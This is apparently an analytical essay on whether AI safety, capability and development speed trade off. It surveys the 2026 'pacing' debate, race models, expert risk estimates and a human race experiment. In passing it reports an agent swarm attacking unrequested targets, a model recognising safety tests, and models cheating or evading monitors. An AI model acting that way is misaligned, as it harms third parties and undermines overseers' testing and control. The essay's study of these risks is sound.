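# Evidence for Trade-offs Between Capability, Safety and Speed in AI Development

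## What a trade-off claim says, and what would count as evidence for it

A trade-off exists when people can get more of one good thing only by giving up some of another. In artificial intelligence (AI) development, the goods are usually the models' capability, their safety, and the speed at which companies build them. Company heads, governments and critics often claim that such trade-offs exist, for instance that safety training makes models weaker or that racing a rival makes developers careless. These claims matter for decisions such as whether a company should hold back a finished model and whether a government should force it to. The evidence for them ranges from equations and controlled experiments to an account of a single accident.

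### The dispute of September 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 12, 2026), Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow the development of capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, called this "pacing". His two reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, in what became known as the Hugging Face incident. His central claim was that if slowing down gave developers an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and they used that time to advance alignment (getting models to pursue what their makers intend), the risk of something going seriously wrong would fall greatly.

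Several rivals agreed. Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, said "we need to pace the frontier" (*Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, The Indian Express). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, in The Straits Times, also listed as supporters Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft.

President Trump disagreed. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he worried the United States would cede its edge over China, and that he thought winning the competition would itself help with the risks. He said the people raising the alarm were "bringing up things that won't happen". Beijing objected because Amodei had also asked Washington to keep restricting the sale of advanced chips to China. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (ABC News, 2026) reports that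 a foreign ministry spokesman said "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI. An editorial in the state-run newspaper Global Times argued that shutting China out would raise the "risks of loss of control" worldwide, according to *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"* (NDTV).

All of these positions assume a trade-off of some size. Amodei thinks that a modest delay adds a lot of safety. He acknowledges that delay can do harm, and opens the essay with his father, who died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But he thinks delay would sacrifice almost no competitive position, provided that companies coordinate. Trump thinks it would sacrifice a lot and add almost no safety. The Global Times sees an American attempt to stay ahead that makes everybody less safe. They disagree largely about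 how much risk a month of delay removes and how much of a lead it gives up, and none of them offered a measurement of either. When Amodei returned to the subject in November, the blogger thezvi complained in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts rather than argues that careful work can make the risks very small.

### Capability, safety and speed

Capability is how well a model performs tasks. Developers usually measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. Benchmarks make models easy to compare, but they leave out some of what makes a model useful. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan finds AI tools that write research reports more useful than agents that shop on the web, because a shopping agent's mistakes cost money. He says such differences are hard to capture with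 benchmarks alone.

Safety is harder to define. In the September dispute it meant a low probability of catastrophe, which nobody can observe directly. In most studies it means a score for how often a model refuses harmful requests, how often attackers get past its safeguards, or how often it cheats on tasks. Whether such a score is closely related to the probability of catastrophe is a question of construct validity, meaning whether a test measures the property it is named after. Good behaviour in a test is weak evidence about behaviour elsewhere if the model recognises the test, and Luisa Rodriguez (2026), a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that safety testers found OpenAI's model Astra could tell it was being tested about half the time.

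Speed has at least two meanings. One is absolute pace, which researchers measure by the gap between releases, the weeks a company spends on testing, or the capability gained per year. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, used the last measure in a review of Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, WPXI reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The other is position relative to rivals. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A developer can slow down in absolute terms and keep its lead if its rivals slow down too, and much of the September dispute was about whether they would.

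### The frontier of possibilities

Economists draw a trade-off as a curve, called a frontier, that shows the best combinations anyone can achieve with present methods and resources. Here the combinations are of capability, safety and speed.

Suppose that with today's methods, a fixed budget and six months of work, the best models anyone can build score 90 for capability and 60 for safety, 80 for both, or 60 for capability and 90 for safety. A model that scores 80 for capability and 60 for safety is inside the frontier formed by these models. Its developer can gain 20 points of safety without losing capability by adopting better methods that already exist.

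A second developer has the 80/80 model, which is on the frontier. To raise its safety score to 90, it must lower its capability score to 60, giving up twenty points of capability for ten of safety. A third developer, at 90/60, can gain twenty points of safety by giving up only ten of capability. Even in this simple example, the amount of capability a developer must give up for a given gain in safety depends on where it starts.

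If someone then invents a better training method that makes 90/80 possible, the frontier has moved, and the second developer can gain ten points of capability without losing any safety. Speed matters because the frontier also depends on development time. With eight months instead of six, a developer might reach 85 on both scores, and with four it might reach only 70 on both.

The example also shows how easily people misread evidence. A new model that is both safer and more capable than its predecessor doesn't prove that there is no trade-off, as observers sometimes conclude. The developer may have started inside the frontier, or a new method may have moved it, and in either case further gains in safety or capability may still require losses in the other. The reverse mistake is to conclude that safety requires a ten-point loss of capability because one model lost that much in safety training.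 The training may have been clumsy, and another team might have achieved the same safety while losing only two points. To locate the frontier, researchers would have to know the best result anyone could achieve, but most studies report only the results of a particular attempt.

### The main claims

The claim that making AI systems safer makes them less capable is separate from the claim that rushing their development makes them less safe. Either could be true without the other.

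The narrowest trade-off claim is that safety training reduces a model's capability. Researchers call this loss, measured against the same model without that training, the alignment tax or safety tax. The claim is comparatively easy to test, since a laboratory can train the same model with and without safety training.

Another claim is that competition or haste reduces safety. Racing means developing faster than one otherwise would because a rival might get there first. Rodriguez explains that every week a company holds back, its rivals can release something better and win customers, investors and researchers, so no company wants to slow down first, even if all of them think a slowdown would be safer. She adds that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to say that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar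 AI safety paradox*, cites a Goldman Sachs figure of more than $7 trillion in spending on AI over five years, which the companies will have to earn back. All of this is evidence of an incentive to cut corners, which theorists have modelled mathematically, but it doesn't show that any company has cut them.

The third claim is that safety work or regulation slows development. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, accepts a version of it. He warns that premature regulation could be ill-conceived and obstruct progress, while moving too slowly on rules could mean tolerating high levels of risk. Before it sold shares to the public, Anthropic similarly warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" (quoted by Tech Trenches in *Same Song, New Ticker*). A company has legal reasons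 to be truthful in such a document, but also to list everything that might conceivably go wrong, so the warning is better evidence that Anthropic considers a slowdown possible than that the slowdown is large.

The last claim is about capability itself, and people disagree even about whether more capability makes AI more or less safe. Amodei argues that a swarm as misaligned as the one in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could have done catastrophic damage. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against carelessly built AI. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. These views are compatible, because more capability can increase the damage a bad model does and also improve the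 means of preventing it. Which effect is larger may change over time.

### One model, one company, the whole industry

A trade-off can exist at one level but not at another. Suppose a company pauses for a month to improve its security. Its model may get the same scores when it comes out a month later, but the company loses ground because, as Rodriguez says, its competitors are now about a month ahead. She thinks the company would lose more ground if a rival's AI were doing all of that rival's research, since the rival could then make several months of progress in that month. If every company pauses together, none falls behind, and the only loss is that the public gets the benefits a month later.

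Much of the September argument went wrong on this point. David Sacks, who co-chairs a White House advisory council on science and technology, told the company heads that they could slow down on their own. Any one company could, but Amodei's proposal concerned what happens when some companies slow down and others do not. Amodei answered that coordinated pacing would sacrifice neither commercial advantage nor the American lead, but that holds only if the coordination includes everyone who matters. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute reasonably asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricts China's access to computing power.

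The effects at different levels can be opposed. Amodei concedes that a careful company improves its rivals' practices more when it leads, and that leading also accelerates the field. Such a company could make its own models safer while speeding up the industry, and a study of that company alone would find only the first effect.

### How much a claim asserts

"Racing harms safety" might mean that it did so once, or that it always must. Claims of different strength need different evidence.

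| Strength of claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| It has happened | A company shortened its safety tests to beat a rival | One well-documented case, including what the company would otherwise have done |
| It usually happens | Most companies under pressure shorten their tests | A count over many companies, chosen without regard to the result |
| X causes it | Pressure from rivals is what shortens the tests | A comparison between cases that differ in the pressure and in little else |
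| It cannot be avoided | No company under pressure can keep its tests long | An argument that rules out every way around, with assumptions that hold in practice |

Even the weakest claim can be hard to establish. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had delayed a training run by at least six weeks, but Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company had seen the original date.

The strongest claim is the easiest to refute, since one clear exception is enough, but people still make it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told Mills that he does not believe AI can be safely scaled. Akshay Krishnaswamy, chief architect at the software company Palantir, told her that human willpower can find a way. Kokotajlo would need a reason why every method must fail, while Krishnaswamy would need only one method that works on models more powerful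 than any that exist today. Mills reports what each man believes, which doesn't settle the question.

### Some statistical terms

A correlation is a number from -1 to +1 that measures how closely two measures follow a straight-line relation. At +1 they rise and fall together exactly, at -1 one falls exactly as the other rises, and at 0 there is no straight-line relation. Suppose someone compares ten models and finds a correlation of +0.5 between capability and safety scores, meaning that the more capable models tended to score higher on safety. With only ten models, the usual 95 percent confidence interval, which is the range of values that the data leave plausible, runs from about -0.2 to +0.86. The true relation might therefore be strongly positive, absent or slightly negative.

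Small samples are misleading about rare disasters in the same way. If each release of a new model carried a 14 percent risk of catastrophe, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of getting through twenty releases without one. Twenty safe releases therefore do little to rule out risks that most people would find intolerable.

A confounder is a third factor that affects both of the things being compared and can create or hide a link between them, even in a large sample. Money is an obvious candidate, because a rich laboratory can afford both more computing power and a bigger safety team. Its models may therefore score well on both capability and safety, even if every team there has to give up some capability for each gain in safety. The best remedy is a control group, made up of cases that resemble the others in every respect except the factor under study. Experimenters create one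 by randomly assigning people or models to the two groups, but nobody can do this with whole companies.

Researchers can also mislead themselves when they analyze their data. If there is no real effect, a comparison still has a 5 percent chance of passing the conventional test of significance. Someone who tries twenty independent comparisons of this kind has about a 64 percent chance of getting at least one false positive. Preregistration guards against this by having researchers commit to an analysis in writing before they see the data. An analysis chosen afterwards is exploratory, so it can suggest an idea, but other data have to test it.

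Selection on the outcome means choosing cases because the result of interest occurred, which leaves out contrary cases. Suppose an investigator finds that nine of ten AI accidents involved a rushed schedule. This would not be evidence that rushing makes accidents more likely if nine of ten projects without accidents were also rushed.

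## Mathematical models of racing and slowing down

There have been too few races to build advanced AI to measure how often haste ends badly. *To regulate or not* (2019), which describes an early model of such a race, gives this shortage of data as the reason for using a model. A modeller specifies the players, the choices open to them and what each outcome is worth to each player, then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The conclusions follow mathematically from the assumptions, so most doubts about the models below concern whether those assumptions describe real companies.

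### A race between three teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to µ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winning team's s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

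A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, it gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The remaining parameter, µ, measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is large, the advantage a team gains by dropping all precautions is small compared with the differences in capability between teams.

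Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to the team and losing to an equally careful rival is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se, so the higher chance of winning adds εse/µ to its expected payoff. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now less likely to succeed by ε, which subtracts ε/n. The two effects are equal when s = µ/(en). If µ is at least en, no team gains by lowering its safety, so every team takes complete precautions.

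If three teams start with complete precautions, with µ = 1 and e = 0.5, a team that lowers its safety by 0.03 raises its chance of winning from about 33 to 36 percent. It values winning 0.5 more than losing, so the better chance of winning raises its expected payoff by 0.015, while the lost safety lowers it by only 0.01. The team therefore reduces its safety, and so do the others. They stop at s = 2/3, where the gain and loss from a further cut of 0.03 would both be 0.01, and the chance of disaster is one in three.

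All three teams are worse off than when they started. Under the payoff formula in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), a later paper that builds on this model, each team's expected payoff is 0.44, compared with 0.67 under complete precautions. But if only one team restored its precautions, it would mostly make it easier for its rivals to win.

Small changes to the example have large effects. Adding a fourth team raises the chance of disaster from 33 to 50 percent. If enmity falls from a half to a third, or µ rises from 1 to 1.5, the chance of disaster falls to zero.

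Information about capability makes this race more dangerous. If each team knows its own capability but not the others', a weak team has reason to take more risk, and the chance of disaster in the example rises to 62.5 percent. If every team's capability is public, the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead. Suppose the lead is 0.2, so the second team can win only by setting its safety 0.2 below the leader's. If the leader chooses 0.4, the second team would have to choose 0.2. Because it values a rival's success half as much as its own, it values a 20 percent chance of succeeding itself the same as a 40 percent chance that the leader succeeds. It therefore gains nothing by undercutting the leader, who can keep its safety at 0.4. Averaged over all possible leads, the chance of disaster is 53 percent.

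More competition doesn't always raise the risk in this model. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks, and a weak team rarely wins when there are many teams. At µ = 4 and the same enmity, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7 to 4.0 percent.

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that precautions slow a team down when they defined its score as capability minus safety (c − s). Their model therefore can't be evidence that precautions do so, but it shows how far competition would push teams to cut precautions if precautions did slow them down. A developer inside the frontier of possibilities, which could become safer without becoming slower, has no reason to cut the precautions that don't slow it down.

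### Dividing resources and responding to rivals

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models the trade-off as the result of a limited budget. Each firm divides its resources between safety and speed, and spending more on speed raises its chance of being first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). When a fixed pool of industry resources is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and the risk of doom once AGI arrives goes up.

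They also find a critical market size above which firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. In smaller markets, firms expect to benefit from achieving AGI. Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. Limiting resources could therefore help in some markets and do harm in others. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise claim only that measures such as consolidation or a cautious public competitor can improve welfare in some environments.

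Firms in both of these models choose once, whereas real companies can watch a rival and change course. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows for this. It was written after Amodei's call for pacing and examines whether two profit-maximizing firms could pace themselves without government intervention.

At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between zero (a pause) and one (full speed). A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between zero and one. Both firms face the risk of a disaster that would end all their profits, but only while the more capable firm is above the threshold. Before a disaster, a firm's profits grow with its own capability and shrink with its rival's, but if both advance equally, both earn more.

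Suppose that profits grow by 4 percent a month when both firms race, and that safety advances at half of full speed. If the firms pace themselves to stay level with the threshold, profits grow by 2 percent a month. Racing exposes them to a constant monthly risk of disaster. Both are better off pacing if that risk is above 2 percent, which is the growth they give up by pacing, and better off racing if it is below.

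Mutual benefit isn't enough to keep the firms at the same pace, because a firm that speeds up alone also takes profits from its rival. In the pacing equilibrium, the rival responds by racing until it has caught up, so the lead is temporary. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is low. When the risk is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. At intermediate levels both are possible, and which one occurs may depend on what each firm expects of the other. Faster safety progress and more patient firms also favour pacing.

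Secrecy makes pacing harder. A firm that can develop a model internally for some time before its rival sees it can build a larger lead before the rival responds, so it is more tempted to break away. Armstrong and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that information raises the risk, but the teams in their model can use information only to calculate how much safety to give up, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can use it to respond to a rival that speeds up. Companies observe and react to each other's releases, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is probably the better guide to whether they should disclose their internal capabilities.

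Both models also assume that the players calculate correctly. Laboratory tests of race behaviour, such as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), can check this assumption.

### How much a month of delay is worth

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Li Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to estimate how much faster AI develops in a race than in a coordinated slowdown. Gan models three laboratories during a "takeoff", the period between an AI that can fully automate coding and an AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power ("compute") to put into capability research. Safety research gets a fixed 5 percent, and the rest goes to serving customers.

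In this model, risk comes from each month that an AI system of a given capability is in use and from each step up to a stronger system. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both risks from then on. A slower laboratory therefore reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge but spends longer exposed at each level, so delay helps only if the extra knowledge reduces risk by more than the longer exposure adds.

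Gan adds the monthly risks into a cumulative hazard H. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where e here is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, so a hazard of 1.39 gives a probability of 75 percent. The three laboratories acting together would accept another month of delay if it lowered H by at least 0.0025. This threshold is the monthly discount rate, the fraction of their value lost when benefits arrive a month later.

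A laboratory deciding on its own requires a much larger reduction in H before it will accept a month of delay. It counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, because the other two laboratories bear the rest, and this triples the required reduction to 0.0075. The laboratory also competes for a commercial prize worth half of the industry's final value, and a one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. Competition for this prize adds 0.075 to the required reduction, bringing it to about 0.083, or 33 times what the group would require.

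| Situation in Gan's baseline | Length of takeoff (months) | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two laboratories race | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three laboratories race | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five laboratories race | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three follow a common rule | 69 | 6% |
| Three follow a common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 30 | 47% |

If one laboratory slows to the pace set by the common rule, the others, which don't have to, slow only a little, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. This supports Amodei's view that coordination matters. Gan also finds that laboratories would slow to the coordinated pace if each published all its capability findings immediately, since nobody could then get ahead. Gan concedes that in practice publication would be late and incomplete, and would also reach foreign rivals.

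The row for three racing laboratories reflects Gan's assumptions rather than a finding. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from *How to pace the US frontier*, which Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published in August 2026. Gan also assumed that racing laboratories put half their compute into capability research, and set the strength of the contest to produce that share. The model therefore can't confirm that competition for the prize drives real companies. Gan acknowledges that the calibration largely determines how much of the required reduction comes from the contest.

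Even in the model, the importance of the contest depends on whether it is removed first or second. Removing it first closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. Removing it after making each laboratory count the full hazard its research adds closes only 39 percent.

The common rule would give capability research only 0.06 percent of compute, almost halting it for nearly six years. The laboratories in Gan's model care only about what they have at the end, so neither the revenue they earn on the way nor the public's benefit from better models counts against delay. Gan lists both omissions among the limits of the results, and including them could change the best pace substantially.

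### When competition raises safety

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about competition. In this model, one company provides a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with chatbots. If a chatbot gives customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. An agency can reduce such accidents by paying for more safety training, and each accident it avoids lowers its costs.

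A firm with lower costs sells more, partly at its rivals' expense. Suppose two firms sell moderately similar products at a cost to each firm of 0.4 per unit, on a scale where 1 is the most any customer would pay. If one firm cuts its unit cost to 0.3 through safety training, Tsoy's sales formula implies that its profits before paying for the training rise by about 49 percent and its rival's fall by about 11 percent. The firm ignores its rival's loss when deciding how much to spend, so competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. The provider may invest too little because the firms keep part of the benefit of its work.

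The two kinds of model differ in who pays for an accident and in what a firm gains by skimping.

| Model | What a firm gains by skimping on safety | Who bears the harm | Effect of more competition on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | A better chance of being first | Every team | Usually lowers it |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Resources for reaching AGI sooner | Potentially everyone | Lowers it |
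| Tsoy | The money it would have spent on safety training | The firm whose product fails | Generally raises it among firms that sell products |

Making the careless firm bear the risk it creates may not be enough to reverse the effect. In *To regulate or not*, unsafe teams bear the risk but also develop faster, so racing may still benefit them if the prize is large enough. In Tsoy's model, firms get no prize for being first. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that extra safety training never makes an AI model less useful, because firms can choose training that avoids the loss.

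Each model therefore fits different harms. A travel agency can expect to hear from a customer who got bad advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source. It gives the example of AI-generated intimate images, whose victims suffer harm that the developer doesn't. Competition could make chatbots more reliable while leaving developers with too little reason to prevent such images or a loss of control. The number of customer complaints would then be a misleading measure of how competition affects catastrophic risk.

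### How 75 percent becomes 51 percent

In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks who should give up compute so that safety research can have more. At full speed, a laboratory puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers. Under the policy Gan examines, the extra safety compute comes entirely from customers, and more of it comes early in the takeoff. Customers may lose at most 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the takeoff, or about two months' worth. Gan reports that the policy reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the initial probability is lower.

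In terms of cumulative hazard, the first fall is from 1.39 to 0.71 and the second from 0.29 to 0.15, both reductions of a little under a half. The policy roughly halves the cumulative hazard, so how much it reduces the risk depends on the probability one starts with. For someone who thinks the risk at full speed is 5 percent, the same formula gives about 2.6 percent under the policy. The policy therefore reduces the risk by between 2 and 24 percentage points, depending on whose estimate of the starting risk is used.

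The halving also depends on expert judgement. The AI Futures Project estimated the risk at 75 percent at full speed and around 40 percent under a system in which outside assessors limit each company's risk. Gan used the 40 percent for a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff, with safety research continuing at its usual 5 percent of compute. For the pause to lower the risk from 75 to 40 percent, the year of safety research has to remove nearly two-thirds of all later hazard, so Gan set the productivity of safety research to produce that reduction. Gan acknowledges that applying the 40 percent to a pause is a modelling assumption.

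Gan assumes that half of all safety learning happens without any dedicated compute and that the other half grows with the square root of the share of compute that safety research gets. Quadrupling the share from 5 to 20 percent therefore makes learning 1.5 times as fast. By month 15 of the takeoff, the additional knowledge cuts the remaining hazard by a further 48 percent. Gan also assumes that three-quarters of the hazard comes in the second half of the capability scale, which at full speed takes only the last three months. A constant 20 percent share thus cuts the total hazard by about half, and Gan's formulas again give a probability of about 51 percent. Customers would lose about 18 percent of their services under this cruder policy. Gan's early spending reduces that loss, but the size of the safety benefit comes mainly from how productive Gan assumes safety research to be.

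Gan (2026) acknowledges in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how productive safety research is. If its productivity were a quarter lower than assumed, the probability of catastrophe at full speed would be 86 percent, and if it were twice as high, 32 percent. The claim that delay makes AI safer also depends on this productivity, because if safety research produced no knowledge, slowing down would only lengthen the exposure to danger, and neither racing laboratories nor a coordinated group would do it.

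Gan calls the percentages a conditional scenario built from risk judgements. Such a scenario is useful for checking whether a person's beliefs are consistent. Anyone who accepts the 75 percent, the 40 percent and the rest of Gan's assumptions must also believe that a year of safety research using 5 percent of a laboratory's compute removes nearly two-thirds of later hazard. A safety researcher who finds this far too optimistic has to change one of the percentages or reject part of the model.

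The directions of the effects are more reliable than their sizes. Three laboratories race faster than a common rule would allow whether the starting risk is 75 or 25 percent. Laboratories also race harder when safety increases. If every laboratory had to put 25 percent of its compute into safety, racing laboratories would raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent, and the risk would fall only to 54 percent. Under a common rule with the same safety share, the risk would be about 4 percent.

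But changing the inputs can reverse some results. In the baseline, taking safety compute from customers sacrifices less than taking it from capability research, provided customers can use the compute that capability research frees when the takeoff ends. The opposite is true if capability research uses more than about 64 percent of compute, rather than the assumed 50 percent. Gan reports that, according to one frontier laboratory's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. With those figures, taking the compute from capability research sacrifices less. A regulator could check this input in a company's books, and it matters more for the choice of policy than the second digit of the 51 percent figure.

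The model can't be calibrated if the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months or if the risk at full speed is below about 12 percent, because no strength of contest then makes racing laboratories put half their compute into research. Both are real possibilities. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project's own forecasting model gives median takeoff lengths of 9 to 18 months, and surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 percent. Gan fairly objects that those surveys don't ask about a full-speed takeoff, for which the risk ought to be higher, but a reader who puts that risk at 10 percent still can't use the baseline race.

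### How far to trust the experts' numbers

The AI Futures Project's figures of 18 months, 75 percent and 40 percent are the conclusions of imaginary risk assessors in an example. The project spent "the better part of a week" on a whole set of proposals for regulating the pace of AI. It said it was highly uncertain about the speed of a takeoff and the difficulty of alignment, then gave some concrete numbers "for the sake of example". It did not conduct, or claim to conduct, a formal elicitation of expert judgement, which would ask several people separately, record their reasons and publish the spread of their answers.

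In the paper on risk ceilings, Gan writes that the AI Futures Project "estimates" that a full-speed takeoff takes 1.5 years. This makes the figure seem more authoritative, and someone who read only that paper could think it came from a study. In other papers, Gan describes the numbers more carefully, as judgements from a worked example.

Gan found the same 75 percent in a 2025 essay by Ryan Greenblatt, for a takeoff with almost no safety effort. The lower figure, 25 percent, comes from the forecasting group Samotsvety, which gave it in 2022 as the probability that misaligned AI takes over by 2100. These are answers to different questions, so the agreement on 75 percent is weak support, and the gap between 75 and 25 percent overstates the disagreement by an unknown amount.

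The experts who supplied the numbers also have a stake in the answer. Semafor reports that their group, the AI Futures Project, is advocating a temporary pause in frontier research by the United States and China, a policy that the numbers support. Its members may well favour a pause because they believe the risk is high, but a reader can't tell whether their advocacy influenced their estimates. A low estimate from a company that profits from moving quickly would raise the same problem. Estimates from people who have no position on pacing would help.

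Experts' past forecasts of AI progress have been too cautious on average. The Forecasting Research Institute polls AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) says that recent benchmark performance suggests the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports that the median expert nevertheless expected AGI only in 2050, using a demanding definition and assuming that it arrives before 2100.

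The AI Futures Project has long expected faster progress than that, so the institute's finding somewhat supports its view on speed. The project has also changed its own forecasts. Within about three months, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that automates coding from late 2029 to an earlier date.

A good record of predicting the speed of AI progress would be only weak evidence for the 75 percent estimate, though. Someone can predict benchmark scores well and still be wrong about how often powerful models escape control, and someone who underestimates progress doesn't necessarily underestimate danger. The experts' record is even less relevant to the estimated fall from 75 to 40 percent, because that estimate requires judging how much safety researchers would achieve with time they have never had, working on models that don't yet exist.

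Forecasts of how much a slowdown would reduce risk can rarely be scored, even afterwards. Suppose one forecaster says that a slowdown would reduce the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent, and another says that the risk is 40 percent with or without a slowdown. If governments then enforce a slowdown and no catastrophe follows, both forecasters get the same score, because both gave that outcome a probability of 60 percent. They disagree about whether the slowdown reduced the risk, but scoring them differently would require knowing what would have happened without it.

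If there were many similar takeoffs, researchers could compare those that slowed down with those that didn't, but there may be only one. Even if there were several, governments would presumably slow down the ones that looked most dangerous, so danger would confound the comparison. If the catastrophe did happen, it would show only that an event with a 40 percent probability had occurred.

Forecasters can be tested on the steps in between. The AI Futures Project proposes that governments limit the compute that goes into research and measure capabilities regularly, and it has modelled how much such limits would slow progress. If a government adopted the limits, those projections could be checked within months. Forecasters could also predict how much a fixed amount of extra safety compute would reduce the rate at which models cheat or evade their monitors, and a laboratory could run the trial.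 At present there is hardly any reason to prefer one expert's version of the number to another's. Success at such forecasts would provide some, though it wouldn't verify the 40 percent.

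## Experiments in which people play a development race

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han studied how people behave in a race like those in the mathematical models. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, they recruited people online and had them play such a race in pairs for money.

### The rules of the game

Each participant ran an imaginary company that competed with one other player's. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid more immediately. Against a Safe rival, it earned 2.4 units of experimental money while Safe earned 1, and against an Unsafe rival, it earned 2 while Safe earned 0.6. After the fifth round and each later one, the race had a 20 percent chance of stopping. Whoever was ahead when it stopped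 won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Under the 60 percent cap, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of a setback. Losers kept their small earnings from each round, however often they had chosen Unsafe.

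Two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 units each. If both always chose Unsafe, they could expect about 61 units each under the 10 percent cap, 27 under the 60 percent cap and 7 under the 90 percent cap.

### The planned comparisons

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their hypotheses in May 2024. They predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often under the 90 percent cap than under the 60 percent cap, and that people's attitudes to risk would affect how often they chose it. The data supported neither prediction.

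From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time under both caps. The higher cap may still have had a small effect, since variation between participants implies a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. The two treatments also ran on different dates with different mixes of people, and South Africans made up 23 percent of one group and 43 percent of the other. But these figures are hard to reconcile with a large drop in Unsafe play, even though the higher cap made mutual Unsafe play much less profitable.

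The researchers measured attitudes to risk by having participants choose one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up whose co-authors include Fernández Domingos and Han, reports a correlation of -0.015 between this choice and Unsafe play among 341 participants. The confidence interval runs from about -0.12 to +0.09, so any straight-line relation is weak.

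The 10 percent cap was not in the original plan. Fernández Domingos and Han added it after seeing many people open with Unsafe and then respond to their rival, a pattern that led them to revise their theoretical model. Participants chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time under this cap, eight percentage points more than under the others, though one figure caption in the paper reverses the direction. The difference is narrowly significant in a test that treats every participant as independent, but the two members of a pair influence each other. In a regression that accounts for this and for nationality, age, sex and risk attitude, the difference is no longer significant. The 64 percent figure is also not good evidence of recklessness, because under this cap a pair earned slightly more by always choosing Unsafe than by always choosing Safe.

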